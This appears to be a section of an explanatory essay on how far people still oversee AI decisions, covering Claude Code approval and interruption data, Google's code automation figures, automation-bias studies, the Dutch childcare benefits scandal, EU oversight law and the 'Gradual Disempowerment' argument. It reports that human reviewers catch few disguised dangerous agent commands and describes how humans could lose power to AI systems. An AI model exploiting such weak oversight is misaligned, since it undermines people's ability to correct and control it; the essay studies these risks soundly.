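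Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe danger. This matters because companies train models partly on what people like. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the scoring models that Anthropic uses in training and found that it did little to encourage or discourage such answers. The dangers also became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed or whether different people were using it and leaving ratings.

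Nearly all of this is weak delegation. A person who used to decide alone or ask a friend now asks Claude, but she still has to press "send" herself. She can ignore Claude's advice later, but she can't take back a message she has already sent.

### What programmers leave to agents

Coding agents make hundreds of small decisions and carry them out themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code normally asked for approval before each action, but users could switch this off. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

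Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they still supervised Claude, but had switched from checking every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to correct Claude or give it missing information. But users who let more mistakes through at the start will also have more to correct later, so more interruptions don't prove better supervision.

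People supervised customers' agents least on the most complex tasks, where they had some involvement in 67 percent of actions, compared with 87 percent on the simplest tasks and 73 percent overall. Only 0.8 percent of actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer. These figures are Claude's own estimates, and nearly half of the actions were in software, where mistakes are unusually easy to undo.

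Having a person approve each action may not be much of a safeguard anyway. Anthropic reports that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most requests may deserve approval, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in one test people caught a disguised dangerous command only 13.6 percent of the time, while an automatic check caught it 89 percent of the time. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic checking the default for most of its paying users. Software now does most of the approving that was once left to people, who instead decide beforehand what the agent may access.

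Google's figures show how hard it is to say whether a decision still needs a person. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25 percent in October 2024 and that developers review the code afterwards. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found that AI was automating some parts of AI research "but humans remain involved". As of September, about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person.

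Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article about self-improving AI, explains where the 88 percent figure comes from. Google DeepMind counted a proposed change as fully autonomous if people had given the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. By that definition, 11.9 percent of changes were fully autonomous and the other 88.1 percent were not. But AI did 91.3 percent of the coding, and a change counted as needing a person if an engineer gave three short instructions, even if AI wrote every line. The figure shows that people still steer most changes, but not how closely they check them.

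Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, writes that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Code is arriving faster than people can control it, which closely resembles the crisis Beniger described on the railways. The railways solved their crisis by hiring managers, while Anthropic has started to solve its version with more AI.

### How well people check a machine's advice

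Psychologists have studied how people rely on automated advice since long before chatbots. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who faced the same events without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

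Experts do better, but by less than one would hope. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the ratings wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
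| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Great | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the scans that the AI rated incorrectly, and they overruled it on nearly a fifth of the scans it rated correctly. Suppose a much better AI rates 10,000 scans and gets 500 wrong. If reviewers made mistakes at the same rates, they would leave about 270 of those errors in place and replace about 1,700 correct ratings with wrong ones, raising the total from 500 errors to nearly 2,000.

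Real reviewers would probably learn to overrule a good system less often, so this exaggerates the damage, but some damage is realistic. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people alone were better than the AI.

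As AI improves, accuracy becomes a weaker reason to keep a person in charge of each decision. There are other reasons, such as giving the person affected someone who will listen to her and can answer for the result.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Human review of a machine's decisions can also fail. From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a statistical model that learned from past cases to score childcare benefit claims for risk, and officials then checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials received no explanation of why a claim had a high risk score.

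The office could stop a family's payments while it investigated. Under the strict reading of the law at the time, parents who made a small mistake might have to repay a whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The office wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Many families received compensation only years after they had lost their savings or homes.

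The model was one cause among several. Politicians wanted a hard line on fraud, and the courts upheld the strict reading of the law until 2019. Formally, the model only selected whom to investigate, and people made every later decision. They could reverse the model's selection but had no information with which to question it.

People eventually exposed what had happened, including a warning that nobody could have written if the system had had no staff. In 2017 a lawyer inside the tax office sent her superiors a memo saying that the office had wronged parents and should compensate them. They ignored her, but journalists and members of parliament kept investigating, and the memo became public.

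### What European law leaves to people

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, the person consents to it or a law authorises it. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

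Because the rule covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, a company might try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". European regulators say that a reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts have also been fairly strict. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that people had played little more than a symbolic part in Uber's decisions to dismiss some of its drivers. That December, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, so a bank can't avoid the rule just by having an employee relay the score.

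The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and government benefits. Developers have to design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The Act also requires that overseers be aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. For some uses of face recognition and similar technology, two people have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

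Being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. An official with 200 files to review in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, however good her training. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, examines 41 such policies. It concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that promising oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt bad systems. Green wants agencies to show, before using a system, that it is suitable and that their staff can really oversee it.

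Green's proposal fits the evidence better than a general duty to keep a person involved. An agency could test its staff by adding known mistakes to their files and counting how many they catch. If they caught few, the agency would have reason to redesign the process or not to automate the decision. The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that nobody should let AI control critical systems, but European law mostly regulates how people supervise AI in such roles.

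### Gradual disempowerment

So far this has been about individual decisions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what would happen if people handed over nearly all of them. They think the result could be an existential catastrophe even if no AI system ever rebels and each one does what its owner asks. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people a good deal of what they want, though often badly and unfairly.
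2. They do this partly because people vote, shop and protest, and partly because none of these systems can run without people's work.
3. AI could come to do that work better or more cheaply, and whoever refused to use it would lose out to rivals who did.
4. Institutions would then have less reason to serve people, and votes, purchases and protests would also lose much of their force.

The second step of the argument is the new one. Suppose a government gets $90 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on workers' wages and purchases. If it lets schools and hospitals decay, its income falls. If the $90 comes from taxes on the profits of automated companies instead, the same decay costs it very little. Governments have also needed people to serve as soldiers and officials, and people can refuse orders. An army of machines would make it much easier for a government to ignore protesters.

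Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which can buy off the elite and the army and give less attention to everyone else. The economy could change in a similar way. American consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, largely because workers receive about 60 percent of national income. If wages disappeared, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

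Kulveit and colleagues argue that one remedy, taxing the automated companies to give everyone an income, would make people depend on a state that no longer relied on them. People might live very well for a while, as long as whoever controlled the government chose to keep paying them. In the worst case, AI systems and their owners would outbid people for land and energy, and even basic goods would become hard to afford.

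The argument is about a technology that replaces people almost everywhere at once, in running things as well as making them. Earlier machines never replaced people so widely. Taylor's machinist no longer chose his cutting speeds, but his employer still needed him at the lathe, so he could strike over the next change. Telephone companies stopped needing most of their operators, but other employers still needed workers.

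### Whether being needed protects people

History only partly supports the second step. American cotton planters depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them terribly, so being needed is clearly not enough to protect people. It protects them when they can also withhold what others need from them, as the moulders at Watertown could. Some people don't need that protection. Pensioners do little paid work and don't fight in wars, yet many democracies treat them well because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that election results take effect only because officials and soldiers act on them, and that these people have a personal reason to care about pensioners because they have parents themselves.

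Oil gives researchers something closer to a test. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found no general sign that oil or minerals had made them less democratic. Some countries may have depended on oil because they were already poor autocracies with little else to sell.

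Norway is the hopeful example because it was a stable democracy before it found its large oil fields in 1969, and it has stayed one. If AI works in the same way, countries with strong institutions may keep them, and the best time to strengthen them is before the money arrives. But oil replaces only some of what a state needs from its people. Norway's government still needs them to staff its offices, pay taxes and serve in its army, so even clear evidence from oil states wouldn't settle what AI would do.

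*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in scenarios like this one for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This is a weakness because a slow process leaves time to interrupt it. People who lose their jobs in large numbers can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion before those voters can act. But Britain's factory owners delayed the child labour laws and couldn't prevent them.

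One could also accept most of the argument but doubt that humanity as a whole would lose power. Somebody will own the AI systems, and if the systems obey, their owners could gain enormous power over everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition would push the owners to delegate too. An investor who insisted on understanding every trade would lose to one who let AI decide in a thousandth of a second. This answer works for fast markets with many rivals, but a dictator or a monopolist with no serious competitor could keep control. For most people, it might not matter much whether AI or its owners held the power.

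Nobody can test the whole argument until AI has replaced far more work than it has so far. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching for early signs, such as AI's share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. The studies of Claude and the figures from Google are a start, but they cover individual users and programmers, settings where people still give the instructions, own the results and can usually undo them. Similar figures for banks, ministries and armies would be much better evidence of whether institutions are ceasing to need people.
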